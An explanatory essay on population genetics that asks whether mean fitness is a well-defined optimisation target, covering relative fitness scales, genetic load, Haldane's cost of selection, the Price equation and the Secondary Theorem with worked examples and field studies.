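# Is a population's mean fitness a well-defined optimisation target when the fittest trait keeps changing?

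## Absolute fitness, relative fitness and what a target would have to be

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that survive and reproduce better than their rivals become more common in a population. The Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2001) describes it as a difference in survival or reproduction among individuals that goes with a difference in their genes or observable traits. A variant's fitness is a number that measures how well it does, and a population's mean fitness is the average of that number over all its members. People often describe evolution as raising mean fitness, much as an engineer's search procedure raises the score of a design. This comparison assumes that the score keeps the same meaning throughout the search. In living populations, the fittest variant can change from a wet year to a dry one or from one valley to the next, and a variant that does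 well while it is rare can lose its advantage as it becomes common.

### Alleles, types and frequencies

The mathematics of selection belongs to population genetics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006), the field took shape in the 1920s and 1930s, when R.A. Fisher, J.B.S. Haldane and Sewall Wright combined Darwin's theory with Gregor Mendel's finding that organisms inherit discrete particles, the genes. A gene can come in alternative forms called alleles, such as those for round and wrinkled seeds in Mendel's peas. Most animals and many plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and this pair of alleles is the organism's genotype. An allele's frequency is its share of all copies of that gene in the population.

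Here, a type is a genotype or other heritable variant whose frequency an observer can track across generations. In asexual organisms, a type can be an entire genome, because offspring inherit it whole. Sexual reproduction breaks genotypes up, so in sexual species the allele is usually the more durable thing to follow. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter, opens with a passage about Socrates, whose genes may still be in circulation although his genotype died with him.

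Sexual reproduction does not by itself change allele frequencies. Under the Hardy-Weinberg principle of 1908, they stay constant in a large, randomly mating population if selection, mutation, migration and chance are absent. A change in frequency therefore needs a cause, such as selection or drift, which is the chance fluctuation that occurs in any finite population.

### The fitness of an individual and the fitness of a type

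Individual fitness is the number of surviving offspring that one organism leaves. It depends on luck as well as inheritance, since one of two genetically identical seeds may fall on good soil and the other on rock. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012), a philosophical review, distinguishes this "token" fitness from the fitness of a type, and argues that natural selection fundamentally concerns the fitness of types. It also distinguishes the average success that researchers measure among a type's carriers from the underlying tendency that the average estimates. The two can differ by chance, for example when all ten carriers of a good type have a bad year.

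The absolute fitness of a type, written W, is the expected number of offspring, surviving to the same life stage, that a carrier of the type leaves. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, use essentially this definition and point out that it spans one complete life cycle, including both survival and reproduction. An annual plant that sheds a thousand seeds, of which on average two grow up to shed seeds of their own, has an absolute fitness of 2. A type grows in number if W is above 1 and shrinks if W is below 1.

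Counting per generation leaves out how long a generation takes. Smith and colleagues consider an organism that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 and dies at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. It leaves an average of two offspring in its lifetime, and its lineage grows at a rate of 0.1. If both rates double, W stays at 2 but the growth rate rises to 0.2, so the faster-living type will outgrow the slower one although their absolute fitnesses are equal. The two measures carry the same information when all members of a population breed in step and die before the next generation breeds, which the example below assumes.

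Relative fitness, written w, is absolute fitness divided by a reference value. A case in LibreTexts shows why biologists need both. Researchers infected a macaque with a monkey immunodeficiency virus carrying an HIV gene, and after twelve weeks gave it a drug against that gene's product. The viral load began to fall, which suggests that the original strain now had an absolute fitness below 1. A resistant mutant, presumably with an absolute fitness above 1, then went from undetectable in week 13 to the whole viral population by week 20, and the viral load recovered. Absolute fitness determined whether the virus died out or came back, while the ratio of the two strains' absolute fitnesses determined how fast the mutant displaced the original.

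### A worked example

Take an asexual population of two types. Type A has an absolute fitness of 1.2 and type B has 1.5, and each makes up half of the population. Mean absolute fitness is the average weighted by frequency:

W̄ = 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.35

With 100 individuals of each type at the start, the next generation contains 120 of A and 150 of B. The frequency of B has risen from 0.5 to 150/270, or 0.556. Mean absolute fitness is now 0.444 × 1.2 + 0.556 × 1.5 = 1.367.

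Biologists commonly convert these figures into relative fitnesses by comparing them with the current population mean, the fitness of the fittest type, or the fitness of a fixed ancestor (assumed here to be A).

| Reference value | A at the start | B at the start | Mean at the start | Mean after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (absolute fitness) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.367 |
| Population mean | 0.889 | 1.111 | 1 | 1 |
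| Fittest type, B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.911 |
| Fixed ancestor, A | 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.139 |

All four rows describe the same births and deaths. The algebra shows why the reference makes no difference to them. Let p be the frequency of B, and q = 1 − p the frequency of A. After one generation the frequency of B is

p′ = p·W(B) / [p·W(B) + q·W(A)]

Multiply both fitnesses by any constant and it appears once in the numerator and once in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Subtracting p gives the change in frequency:

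Δp = p·q·[W(B) − W(A)] / W̄

With absolute fitnesses this comes to 0.25 × 0.3 / 1.35, and with fitnesses relative to B it comes to 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.9. Both equal 0.0556. LibreTexts notes that fitness needs specifying only up to an arbitrary constant. As long as the two fitnesses stay the same, the ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 each generation, so B makes up about 90% of the population after ten generations and 99% after twenty.

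Because of this cancellation, frequencies alone do not show whether a population is growing or shrinking. Suppose that a harsh season halves both fitnesses, to 0.6 and 0.75. The 200 individuals then leave 60 of A and 75 of B, so the frequency of B is again 0.556, even though the population has shrunk by about a third.

Field biologists can estimate relative fitness without knowing the total number of survivors. LibreTexts describes an experiment on threespine sticklebacks, small fish that mostly have armour plates in the sea but have repeatedly lost them in fresh water. Researchers put young fish with different combinations of two alleles, one for full plating and one for reduced plating, into freshwater ponds and recorded the genotypes again among the adults. Fish with two full-plating alleles fell from 55% of the juveniles to 21% of the adults, while fish with one allele of each kind rose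 from 23% to 53%. Dividing each genotype's adult share by its juvenile share gives its survival relative to the population mean, about 0.4 for the first group and 2.3 for the second. Dividing the first figure by the second cancels out the population mean and shows that fish with two full-plating alleles had about 0.17 times the fitness of fish with one of each.

Smith and colleagues observe that relative fitness, which has no absolute scale, cannot be compared across populations. When individual fitnesses are divided by their population's mean, a thriving population and a dying one both have a mean of exactly 1. Models built on relative fitness alone also need the population size to be set from outside, so the modelled population never shrinks, however low its members' absolute fitness falls.

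Comparisons between experiments can go wrong for a related reason. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, treat absolute fitness as a property of one genotype and relative fitness as a property of two, each specific to one environment, which includes the other organisms present. Microbiologists often grow a mutant in the same flask as the unmutated strain, the wild type, and compare their growth on a logarithmic scale. The mutant's advantage per growth cycle is its growth minus the wild type's, and its advantage per generation is that difference divided by the wild type's growth. Suppose that mutant X grows by 3 units while the wild type beside it grows by 2, and that in another flask mutant Y grows by 4.2 while the wild type grows by 3. Y has the larger advantage per cycle (1.2 against 1), but X has the larger advantage per generation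 (0.5 against 0.4). Fink and Manhart simulated competitions using growth data from yeast mutants and found that the two measures could rank individual mutants very differently. The choice of measure does not affect how frequencies change within a flask, but it can determine which of two mutants from different flasks is considered fitter.

### What would make mean fitness a target

The table complicates the claim that selection raises mean fitness. The same process produced all four rows, but mean fitness stayed constant in one of them because dividing every fitness by the mean always gives a new mean of 1. The statement "mean fitness rises" is therefore neither true nor false until we specify what fitness is measured relative to. Even then, mean fitness is an optimisation target only if it meets three requirements.

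A target has to rank the population's possible states, which are lists of frequencies such as 40% A and 60% B, by a standard that does not depend on which state the population is currently in. Mean fitness relative to the current mean cannot rank states, since it gives them all the same score. Mean fitness relative to the fittest type present also fails, because its divisor changes whenever a new best type appears. Mean absolute fitness in the example meets this requirement because the formula for a state's score, 1.2 + 0.3p, stays the same as p changes.

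The process must also tend to increase the target, though it need not do so every time, because even a superior type often dies out by chance. Smith and colleagues recount Haldane's calculation for a population of constant size, in which a single new mutant has an absolute fitness of 1 + s and everyone else has a fitness of 1. If s is small, the mutant's descendants escape early extinction with a probability of about 2s, so a mutation with a 5% advantage disappears about nine times in ten. A target can still qualify despite such losses if gains outweigh them on average, but not if selection itself tends to lower its value or leave it unchanged while the population keeps changing.

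Finally, nobody may choose the target afterwards to fit whatever happened. Without this restriction, the other two are too easy to satisfy. If a population never repeats a state, we can score each state by its place in the sequence. The scoring standard never changes and the score rises at every step, even if the population changed only by chance. Critics have long made a similar complaint about fitness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness, biologists define "fitter" by reproductive rates because they can measure them, and critics reply that this reduces the theory to the trivial claim that the types that reproduce more are the types that reproduce more. The underlying tendency described in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* avoids this problem if researchers can estimate it from one set of organisms and use it to predict what happens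 to another. That can be hard. Fink and Manhart report that a microbe's growth rate when cultured alone, an obvious candidate for such an estimate, is not enough to predict how the microbe will do in competition.

These requirements separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first claim, that selection acts on differences in fitness, concerns a single generation. The formula for Δp fully expresses it, because it shows that the type with the higher fitness gains in frequency by an amount that depends on fitness ratios. The second is that selection maximises mean fitness. This concerns the population's whole path, so it needs a further premise about whether and how fitness values change. In the example, mean absolute fitness rose by 0.3 × 0.0556 = 0.0167 because A still had a fitness of 1.2, and B of 1.5, after B had become more common.

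That premise cannot hold for long. At 1.5 offspring each, 100 individuals of type B would have about 64 billion descendants after fifty generations. Smith and colleagues note that density regulates all biological populations, since high fitness leads to crowding and crowding lowers fitness. Suppose that crowding keeps the population at 200 and lowers both fitnesses in the same proportion. In the first generation, A then has an absolute fitness of 0.889 and B of 1.111. B still gains on A by a factor of 1.25 per generation and takes over just as quickly as before, but mean absolute fitness is 1 in every generation.

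Smith and colleagues review many of the measures of fitness in use and decline to claim that evolution by natural selection maximises any of them. But the simple version of that claim is true when fitnesses are constant. In the A and B population, mean absolute fitness is measured against a fixed standard, rises every generation towards 1.5, and follows from two numbers that an experimenter could have measured beforehand. How much of this still holds when the fittest type changes with the weather, the region, or the success of the types themselves?

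## Mean fitness measured against the fittest type

The geneticist Orr (2009) writes in *Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics* that fitness is most commonly scaled by dividing each type's fitness by that of the fittest type. The fittest type then has a fitness of 1, and every other type has a fitness of 1 − s, where s, its selection coefficient, is the fraction by which it falls short of the fittest. The population's mean fitness on this scale is W̄/Wmax, where Wmax is the absolute fitness of the fittest type. For the equal mix of A and B, it was 0.9.

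Some writers, including participants in debates about AI, object that this mean cannot show whether a population has improved. They argue that the mean is scaled to the fittest type, which changes when the environment changes or a mutation produces something better. The means at two dates are therefore on different scales, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

### Testing the objection

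Suppose a mutation produces a single carrier of a new type, C, with an absolute fitness of 2.0. In a large population one carrier hardly affects the average, so W̄ is still about 1.35. But Wmax rises from 1.5 to 2.0, so W̄/Wmax falls from 0.9 to about 0.675, even though no organism is doing any worse. If the carrier of C then dies in an accident before breeding, the ratio returns to 0.9.

If C is absent and a change in the environment cuts B's absolute fitness to 1.1, A becomes the fittest type, at 1.2. Mean absolute fitness falls from 1.35 to 1.15, but W̄/Wmax rises from 0.90 to 0.96 because the highest fitness falls proportionally more than the mean. The table adds two harsher seasons, and its last column gives mean fitness relative to type A, treated as a fixed ancestor.

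| Situation, with A and B equally common | W̄ | Wmax | W̄/Wmax | Mean relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.35 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| One carrier of C appears | 1.35 | 2.0 | 0.675 | 1.125 |
| B falls to 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A and B both halve | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| Only A halves | 1.05 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.75 |

The premise that the best type changes needs to be more precise, because the scale depends on how fit the best type is, regardless of which type it is. When both fitnesses halve, B remains the best type and W̄/Wmax stays at 0.90, but mean absolute fitness also halves.

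We can convert between two scales if we know how their reference types compare. B has 0.75 times the fitness of C, so a mean of 0.9 on B's scale is 0.675 on C's. But converting every mean to C's scale makes C a fixed reference, so the population is no longer measured against its current fittest type.

Without such a conversion, W̄/Wmax can fail to reflect even a large and lasting improvement. It equals 1 in a population consisting only of A, only of B or only of C, since every member is then of the best type present. If selection took a population from A through B to C, mean absolute fitness would rise from 1.2 to 2.0, but W̄/Wmax would start and finish at 1. It would drop whenever a better type appeared and rise again as that type spread.

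In a large asexual population, fitter types may arise so often that mean fitness never catches up with the highest fitness. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, discuss a model of this kind that Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher published in 2007. New beneficial mutations keep raising the highest fitness in the population, and mean fitness rises behind it. The gap between the two is called the "lead". If the lead stays at 10% of mean fitness, W̄/Wmax stays at 1/1.1, or about 0.91, however long the population keeps adapting.

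The choice of reference doesn't affect predicted frequencies, because the reference value cancels out. A biologist can even change the reference every generation, since each step of the calculation uses only the fitness ratios at that step.

### Genetic load

Subtracting W̄/Wmax from 1 gives the genetic load, a quantity that population geneticists have argued about for decades:

L = (Wmax − W̄) / Wmax

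Load is the proportion by which the average member of a population falls short of the reference. In the example it is 0.1 at the start, about 0.325 when C appears, and 0.04 after B declines.

The idea began with the study of harmful mutations. According to *Extension of the Haldane-Muller principle of mutation load*, Haldane showed in 1937 that such mutations lower a population's fitness by an amount that depends almost entirely on how often they arise, and hardly at all on how harmful they are. Hermann Muller introduced the word "load" in 1950, when he assessed the impact of mutation on humans. Haldane's result holds because selection removes severe mutations quickly, while mild ones linger in many more carriers. In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) consider a site in the genome where harmful mutations arise at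 a rate u and each copy lowers fitness by s/2. At equilibrium the harmful variant has a frequency of 2u/s. Everyone carries two copies of the site, so the average loss is 2 × (2u/s) × (s/2) = 2u, which does not depend on s.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues point out that the formula for load doesn't specify what Wmax stands for. It could be the fitness of the best type alive, of the best genotype that breeding could assemble from the alleles present, or of an ideal genotype with no harmful mutations. *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology* uses the ideal genotype. At an estimated 2.2 new harmful mutations per person, the average human has e^−2.2, or about 11%, of the ideal genotype's fitness.

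*Inbreeding load in finite populations from dominant and overdominant mutations* instead recalculates Wmax every generation, using the best genotype that the remaining alleles could form. The load can therefore fall even as mean fitness declines. Suppose that half of an asexual population carries a mutation that cuts fitness by 10%. The load is 0.05. If the mutation then spreads by chance to every member, every genotype that the remaining alleles could form includes it, so Wmax falls along with W̄. The load is now zero, although mean absolute fitness has fallen from 95% to 90% of its value without the mutation.

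### Haldane's cost of selection

The choice of Wmax became important when Haldane (1957), in *The cost of natural selection*, estimated how quickly selection can replace one allele with another in a population. His starting example was the peppered moth in industrial England, where smoke had killed the pale lichens on tree trunks and blackened the bark, so birds now found pale moths more easily than dark ones. The frequency of the conspicuous form could halve in a day. Haldane reasoned that if ten other independently inherited characters had come under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. He thought it could well have survived ten such episodes if they had occurred in different centuries.

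He then counted the deaths that one replacement requires. In the asexual case, the new allele has frequency p, the old one has frequency q, and carriers of the old allele are less likely to survive by a fraction k. "Selective deaths" are those the new allele would have prevented, and they make up a fraction kq of the population each generation. Since q falls by about kpq per generation, the ratio of selective deaths to the fall in q is about 1/p, whatever the value of k. Over the whole replacement, selective deaths total about −ln(p₀) times the population size, where p₀ is the new allele's starting frequency. That is 9.2 population sizes for an allele that starts at one in 10,000. Weaker selection spreads the deaths over more generations without reducing their number. The total is usually larger for organisms with two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 30 population sizes as representative.

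To turn this total into a speed limit, Haldane needed to know how much selection a species can sustain. He measured the intensity of selection as the logarithm of the ratio of the best genotype's survival to average survival, and applied the same measure to visible traits. In one London district, 98.5% of babies weighing between 7.5 and 8.5 pounds survived birth and their first month, against 95.5% of all babies, which gives an intensity of 0.03. Babies of the best weight existed, but in a species undergoing many replacements, the corresponding "best genotype" already carries the new allele at every gene concerned, and no individual may have it. If the species completes one replacement every n generations, the intensity relative to that genotype is 30/n. According to Matheson and colleagues, Haldane thought most species could sustain an intensity of no more than about 0.1, which means at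 least 300 generations per replacement.

The proteins of different species seemed to have diverged much faster than this. Motoo Kimura concluded in 1968 that most of these changes were neutral, meaning that chance rather than selection had spread them. In 1971 he and Tomoko Ohta reversed Haldane's calculation to find the load that the observed rate of change would imply if selection were responsible, and considered the result far too large to be credible. The required difference in offspring grows exponentially with 30/n. With one replacement every three generations, 30/n is 10, and the ideal genotype would have to leave e^10, or about 22,000, times as many surviving offspring as the average individual.

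### The dispute over the ideal genotype

Alice Brues argued that the load of a replacement is an artefact of moving the baseline from the old optimum to the new one. A graph in *Substitutional Load*, a Memorial University teaching page, illustrates her point. The mean fitness of a moth population on pale trees climbs from 0.95 to 1.0 over ten generations. The trees then darken, the population becomes "less fit", and its mean climbs again as dark moths take over. Pale moths are easier to find on dark trees, so some of that drop may represent extra deaths. But because the fitnesses are relative, the graph cannot show how much of the drop comes from pale moths doing worse and how much from dark moths doing better.

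In 1970, Warren Ewens raised a different problem, which is that Haldane's best genotype may not exist. If replacements are under way at many genes, the chance that any individual has the better allele at all of them is negligible. Sewall Wright and Ernst Mayr made the same objection. Theodosius Dobzhansky had said that a fly and a person without harmful mutations might be "a superfly and a superman", but that neither had ever existed.

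Ewens compared the mean with the fittest individual likely to be alive. If each new allele has an advantage s, one substitution occurs every n generations, and the current mean fitness is set to 1, the variance in fitness is roughly s/n. In a population of a million, the fittest individual is probably about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, or 4.9 × √(s/n). If this difference equals Haldane's 0.1 and s is 0.01, n is a little over 20 generations instead of 300.

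The gap is just as wide for harmful mutations. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues, including Ewens, consider a human population in which 5% of the genome is functional and two copies of any harmful mutation reduce fitness by 1%. A person with no such mutations would have 4.95 times the average fitness, but the probability that a given person has none is about e^−320. The fittest of a billion people would have about 1.56 times the average. If the entire genome were functional, the ideal person would have 79 trillion times the average fitness and the fittest real one about 7.4 times. In 2017, Dan Graur used the ideal genotype to argue that only a small fraction of the human genome can be functional. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues conclude that load arguments do not set a low limit on this fraction, though they take no position on its true value.

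The ideal genotype sometimes exists in the population. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues calculate that, under plausible assumptions, about 90% of the cells in a population of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* would carry no harmful mutations. For many microbes, then, the ideal genotype is also the fittest one present.

*On the relationship between the load and the variance of relative fitness* concedes that two populations can have different loads and yet be essentially the same, if one of them contains a few exceptionally fit individuals. But load also determines how many offspring the best individuals must be able to produce, which its critics can overlook. For a population to maintain its size, W̄ must be at least 1, so Wmax must be at least 1/(1 − L). A load of 0.9 therefore requires a best type that can leave ten surviving offspring. This argument is sound only when the reference type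 exists, because otherwise no organism has to meet the requirement.

Ewens's correction did not change Haldane's count of the deaths each replacement requires, and a population can lose only its surplus young. In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein derived a limit on the speed of evolution from that surplus alone. If each adult produces k young that could survive in the absence of selection, replacements must be at least ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations apart. With p₀ at one in 10,000, this is 97 generations when k is 1.1 and about 13 when k is 2. The formula does not refer to an ideal genotype. Nei applied it to populations that crowding keeps at a constant size, where it limits only the speed of evolution. Felsenstein applied it to populations in a deteriorating environment, which die out if they cannot evolve fast enough.

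Haldane had assumed that at most about 10% of deaths could be selective. Matheson and colleagues checked this with survival records for 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight combinations of site, watering and planting density. Selective deaths made up 8.5% to 95% of the total. These were experimental plantings of a species that produces many seeds, so the figures may not be typical. Matheson and colleagues also find that no general formula exists for the speed limit once selection acts at several stages of life, because the limit depends on when crowding takes effect. Their method still compares each genotype with the best one present, so if a type like C arrived, the count of selective deaths would rise at once.

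Geneticists no longer show much concern that Haldane's limit holds back adaptation, but populations may still fall short of their optimum. Darlington thought in 1977 that Haldane had overstated the cost, but still considered it high enough that complex organisms in changing environments never finish adapting. In his view, most species are only slightly better than their competitors most of the time.

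### What a different reference costs

The objection to W̄/Wmax is correct about comparisons over time, but it does not apply in the same form to a mean measured against a fixed ancestor. In the table, the mean relative to A stays at 1.125 when C arrives and falls to 0.96 when B declines, as one would want.

But the ancestor's fitness can change. If only A's fitness halves, the mean relative to A rises from 1.125 to 1.75, even though mean absolute fitness falls from 1.35 to 1.05. If the fitness of both types halves, the relative mean stays at 1.125. Using a fixed ancestor as the reference therefore accounts for new types but not for new conditions. To account for both, an experimenter has to preserve the ancestor, for instance in a freezer, and test it beside its descendants in a standard environment. The result holds for that environment, which may no longer be the one the descendants live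 in.

Absolute fitness needs no reference type, but biologists have to count the whole population to measure it, and the count reflects weather, food and enemies as well as selection. Crowding tends to hold the mean near 1 regardless of selection. Numbers can even fall because a favourable allele has spread. Haldane's 1956 note *The relation between density regulation and natural selection* describes caterpillars whose numbers depend mainly on a parasite. Birds eat parasitised and healthy caterpillars alike, which keeps the parasite down. A gene for camouflage spreads because it protects its carriers from birds, but with fewer caterpillars eaten, more parasites survive, and the caterpillars become scarcer. Where cold or some other factor unrelated to crowding already keeps the caterpillars sparse, the same gene makes them more numerous.

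## The Secondary Theorem: how selection changes the mean of any trait

Biologists can compare a population's mean height at two dates without choosing a reference type, because a centimetre is the same length in every generation. Fitness has no such fixed unit, but population geneticists apply the same mathematics to it. They work out how selection changes the mean of any trait, then treat fitness as one more trait.

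### The Price equation

The general form of this mathematics comes from George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970). Frank's *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis* (1997) derives it in a few lines. The parents are divided into groups. Group i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population, and its members have trait value zᵢ and relative fitness wᵢ, which is their fitness divided by the population mean. The group's share of the next generation is qᵢwᵢ.

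This share counts offspring by their parentage, whatever they look like. If the offspring of group i have an average trait value that differs from their parents' by Δzᵢ, the change in the population's mean is

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Collecting the terms in zᵢ gives

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Mean relative fitness is 1, so wᵢ − 1 is the group's deviation from the mean. The first sum is therefore the covariance of relative fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with high trait values tend to leave more offspring. The second is the average change between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness. In the usual notation, where E means "average":

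Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Suppose that type A from the earlier example is 10 cm tall and type B is 12 cm. With equal numbers of each, mean height is 11 cm. A is 1 cm below the mean height and 0.111 below the mean relative fitness, and B is above both by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.111. If offspring are exactly as tall as their parents, the second term is zero and the equation gives a new mean of 11.111 cm. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, since 0.444 × 10 + 0.556 × 12 = 11.111.

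If poor soil makes every offspring 0.2 cm shorter than its parent, the second term is −0.2 and mean height falls by 0.089 cm, even though selection still favours the taller type.

The equation holds for anything that has ancestors and descendants, and Frank mentions the cash flow of businesses competing for market share as one possible use. It is this general because it is an identity, a rearrangement of the definition of a change in the mean. But we can't use it to predict anything unless we can work out what the second term will be before the offspring have grown up.

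### Breeding value

For sexual organisms, the second term is rarely close to zero if z is the measured trait. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, gives two reasons why unusually tall parents tend to have less unusual offspring: their genes recombine with those of less extreme mates, and offspring do not generally inherit the effects of good soil or plentiful food. Geneticists therefore replace the measured trait with its breeding value, the part that parents pass on.

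To find it, they fit a straight-line formula that predicts the trait from the number of copies of each allele an individual carries. The slope for an allele is its average effect, and an individual's breeding value is the sum of the average effects of all its alleles. For example, a plant species might have two equally common alleles of one gene, T and t, that combine at random. Plants with at least one T grow to 12 cm and the rest to 10 cm. The best-fitting line rises by 1 cm for each copy of T.

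| Genotype | Frequency | Height (cm) | Breeding value (cm) | Remainder (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tt | 0.25 | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Tt | 0.50 | 12 | 11.5 | +0.5 |
| TT | 0.25 | 12 | 12.5 | −0.5 |

Tt and TT plants are equally tall, but a TT plant has the higher breeding value because all its offspring receive a T. The variance of the breeding values, called the additive genetic variance, is 0.5 here, out of a total variance in height of 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is also genetic, but it depends on how alleles combine, and sexual reproduction breaks up those combinations.

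Geneticists find breeding values for fitness in the same way, by predicting relative fitness from the alleles an individual carries. The additive genetic covariance between a trait and relative fitness is the covariance between their breeding values. It is positive when the alleles that increase the trait also tend to increase fitness.

### Robertson's theorem

The Secondary Theorem dates from 1966, when the livestock geneticist Alan Robertson, in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle*, analysed how farmers remove cows from a herd at the end of each lactation. He wanted to understand longevity as a heritable trait and its genetic relationship with milk yield. His result is the first term of the Price equation with the breeding value g in place of the measured trait:

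Δz̄ = Cov(w, g)

In 1968 Robertson restated the theorem in terms of the additive genetic covariance, which uses the breeding value for fitness instead of fitness itself. Morrissey and Bonnet (2019), in *Analogues of the fundamental and secondary theorems of selection*, regard the 1966 version as the true theorem. The two versions give the same result if environmental effects on the trait and on fitness are independent of genetic effects. They would differ if, for example, plants with alleles for tallness happened to grow in the best soil.

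Both versions leave out the second term of the Price equation, so they give the total change only if breeding values pass to the next generation unchanged. This condition fails if mutation pushes the trait in one direction, some alleles get into more than their expected share of eggs or pollen, or growing conditions change. It also fails if the alleles' average effects change, which selection itself can cause.

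Suppose a gardener pulls up all the short plants in the table before they flower. The survivors have a relative fitness of 1.333, and the frequency of T rises from 0.5 to 0.667, so the average plant carries 0.333 more copies of T. At 1 cm per copy, mean height should rise by 0.333 cm, which equals Cov(w, g). But when the survivors mate at random, one in nine of their offspring is short, and mean height rises by only 0.278 cm, from 11.5 to 11.778 cm. This is 0.056 cm less than predicted because T is now more common, so an extra copy is more often paired with another T, where it adds no height. The average effect of T has dropped from 1 cm to 0.667 cm.

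The error shrinks quickly as selection weakens. If short plants leave only 10% fewer offspring than tall ones, the theorem gives a rise of 0.0256 cm and the actual rise is 0.0253 cm, so the error falls from 17% of the predicted change to about 1%. *Error bounds for the fundamental and secondary theorems of natural selection* (Nagylaki, 1991) derives general limits on the size of this kind of error. A small absolute error can still matter when the predicted change is close to zero, because the error may then account for most of the actual change.

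### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders have long used a simpler formula:

R = h²S

The response, R, is the change in the trait's mean from one generation to the next. The selection differential, S, is the covariance of the measured trait with relative fitness, which equals the mean of the selected parents minus the mean of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the additive genetic variance divided by the total variance in the trait. The gardener's selected plants averaged 12 cm against 11.5 cm overall, so S was 0.5 cm. Heritability was 0.5/0.75, or 0.667, so R = h²S was 0.333 cm, as before.

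The two methods agree here because height alone determined which plants survived. They diverge when something else affects both the trait and fitness. Suppose that half of a population grows in rich soil, which adds 1 cm to a plant's height, and half in poor soil, which subtracts 1 cm. Genetic variance in height is all additive and equals the variance due to soil, so heritability is 0.5. Plants in rich soil have a relative fitness of 1.2 and those in poor soil 0.8, while height itself has no effect on fitness. Taller plants leave more offspring, and S is 0.2 cm, so the breeder's equation predicts that the next generation will be 0.1 cm taller. But alleles for tallness are equally common in both soils, so they do not become more frequent. Cov(w, g) is zero, and mean height does not change.

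A breeder who selects animals by weight knows that weight is why they were selected, but field biologists can seldom be sure which traits are under selection. They can add more traits to the equation, and a version with many traits is widely used, but it covers only the traits that somebody measured. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that the Secondary Theorem includes the effects of selection on correlated traits whether or not anyone has measured them.

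### Fairy-wrens and sheep

*The ‘algebra of evolution’* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds. Heavier nestlings in this population were more likely to survive, and nestling mass was heritable, yet earlier work had found no change in its mean. The data covered 3,808 nestlings from 1,472 nests in and around Canberra's botanic gardens, over 26 breeding seasons from 1988 to 2013. Field workers weighed the nestlings five to eight days after hatching and recorded which were still alive four weeks after leaving the nest. About 40% died in those four weeks.

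Hajduk and colleagues used genetic paternity tests to build a family tree up to 13 generations deep, so that they could separate the effects of genes from those of surroundings. In 85% of nests, at least one chick had a father other than the resident male. Half-siblings and full siblings therefore grew up in the same nest, which helped the team distinguish resemblance due to genes from resemblance due to a shared upbringing. Their statistical model divided the covariance between mass and survival into parts due to genes, the nest, the fortnight of hatching and the year.

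Hajduk and colleagues then calculated two gradients, each a covariance with survival divided by a variance. The first used measured mass and was 0.108 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.187). The second used breeding values for mass and was −0.025 (−0.19 to 0.107). If mass were the only cause of differences in survival, the two would be equal. Mass and survival each had additive genetic variance, so a lack of heritable differences does not explain the low second gradient. Timing seems to explain part of the difference between the gradients, because some years and some parts of the season produced both heavier chicks and better survival.

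The second interval is wide and overlaps the first, so the result does not prove that extra weight is useless to a young fairy-wren. The result also covers only four weeks of life, and an allele that helps a fledgling could harm it as an adult.

Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, found a similar mismatch using lifetime breeding success. Among the Soay sheep of St Kilda, a group of Scottish islands, larger animals survive better and have more lambs, and body size is heritable. The breeder's equation therefore predicts that the sheep will get larger, but the Secondary Theorem does not. The sheep have become smaller since the study began in 1985. Morrissey and colleagues suspect that unmeasured factors make large size look more advantageous than it is. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show what is causing the change, because a trait's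 breeding values can covary with fitness through selection on some other trait, or by chance.

### Fitness as the trait

Now let the trait be relative fitness itself. The Secondary Theorem gives the change in its mean as the covariance between relative fitness and the breeding value for relative fitness, written g(w). An individual's fitness is its breeding value plus a remainder, and the fitting procedure ensures that the two are uncorrelated. The covariance therefore reduces to the variance of the breeding values:

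Δw̄ = Cov(w, g(w)) = Var(g(w))

When the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance and the result is the Fundamental Theorem, which Fisher published in 1930. Queller notes that this step requires no new assumption. Selection can raise or lower mean height, because a covariance can have either sign. But a variance is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the theorem never predicts a fall in mean fitness. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015) adds that this applies only to the action of natural selection, not to the total change in fitness.

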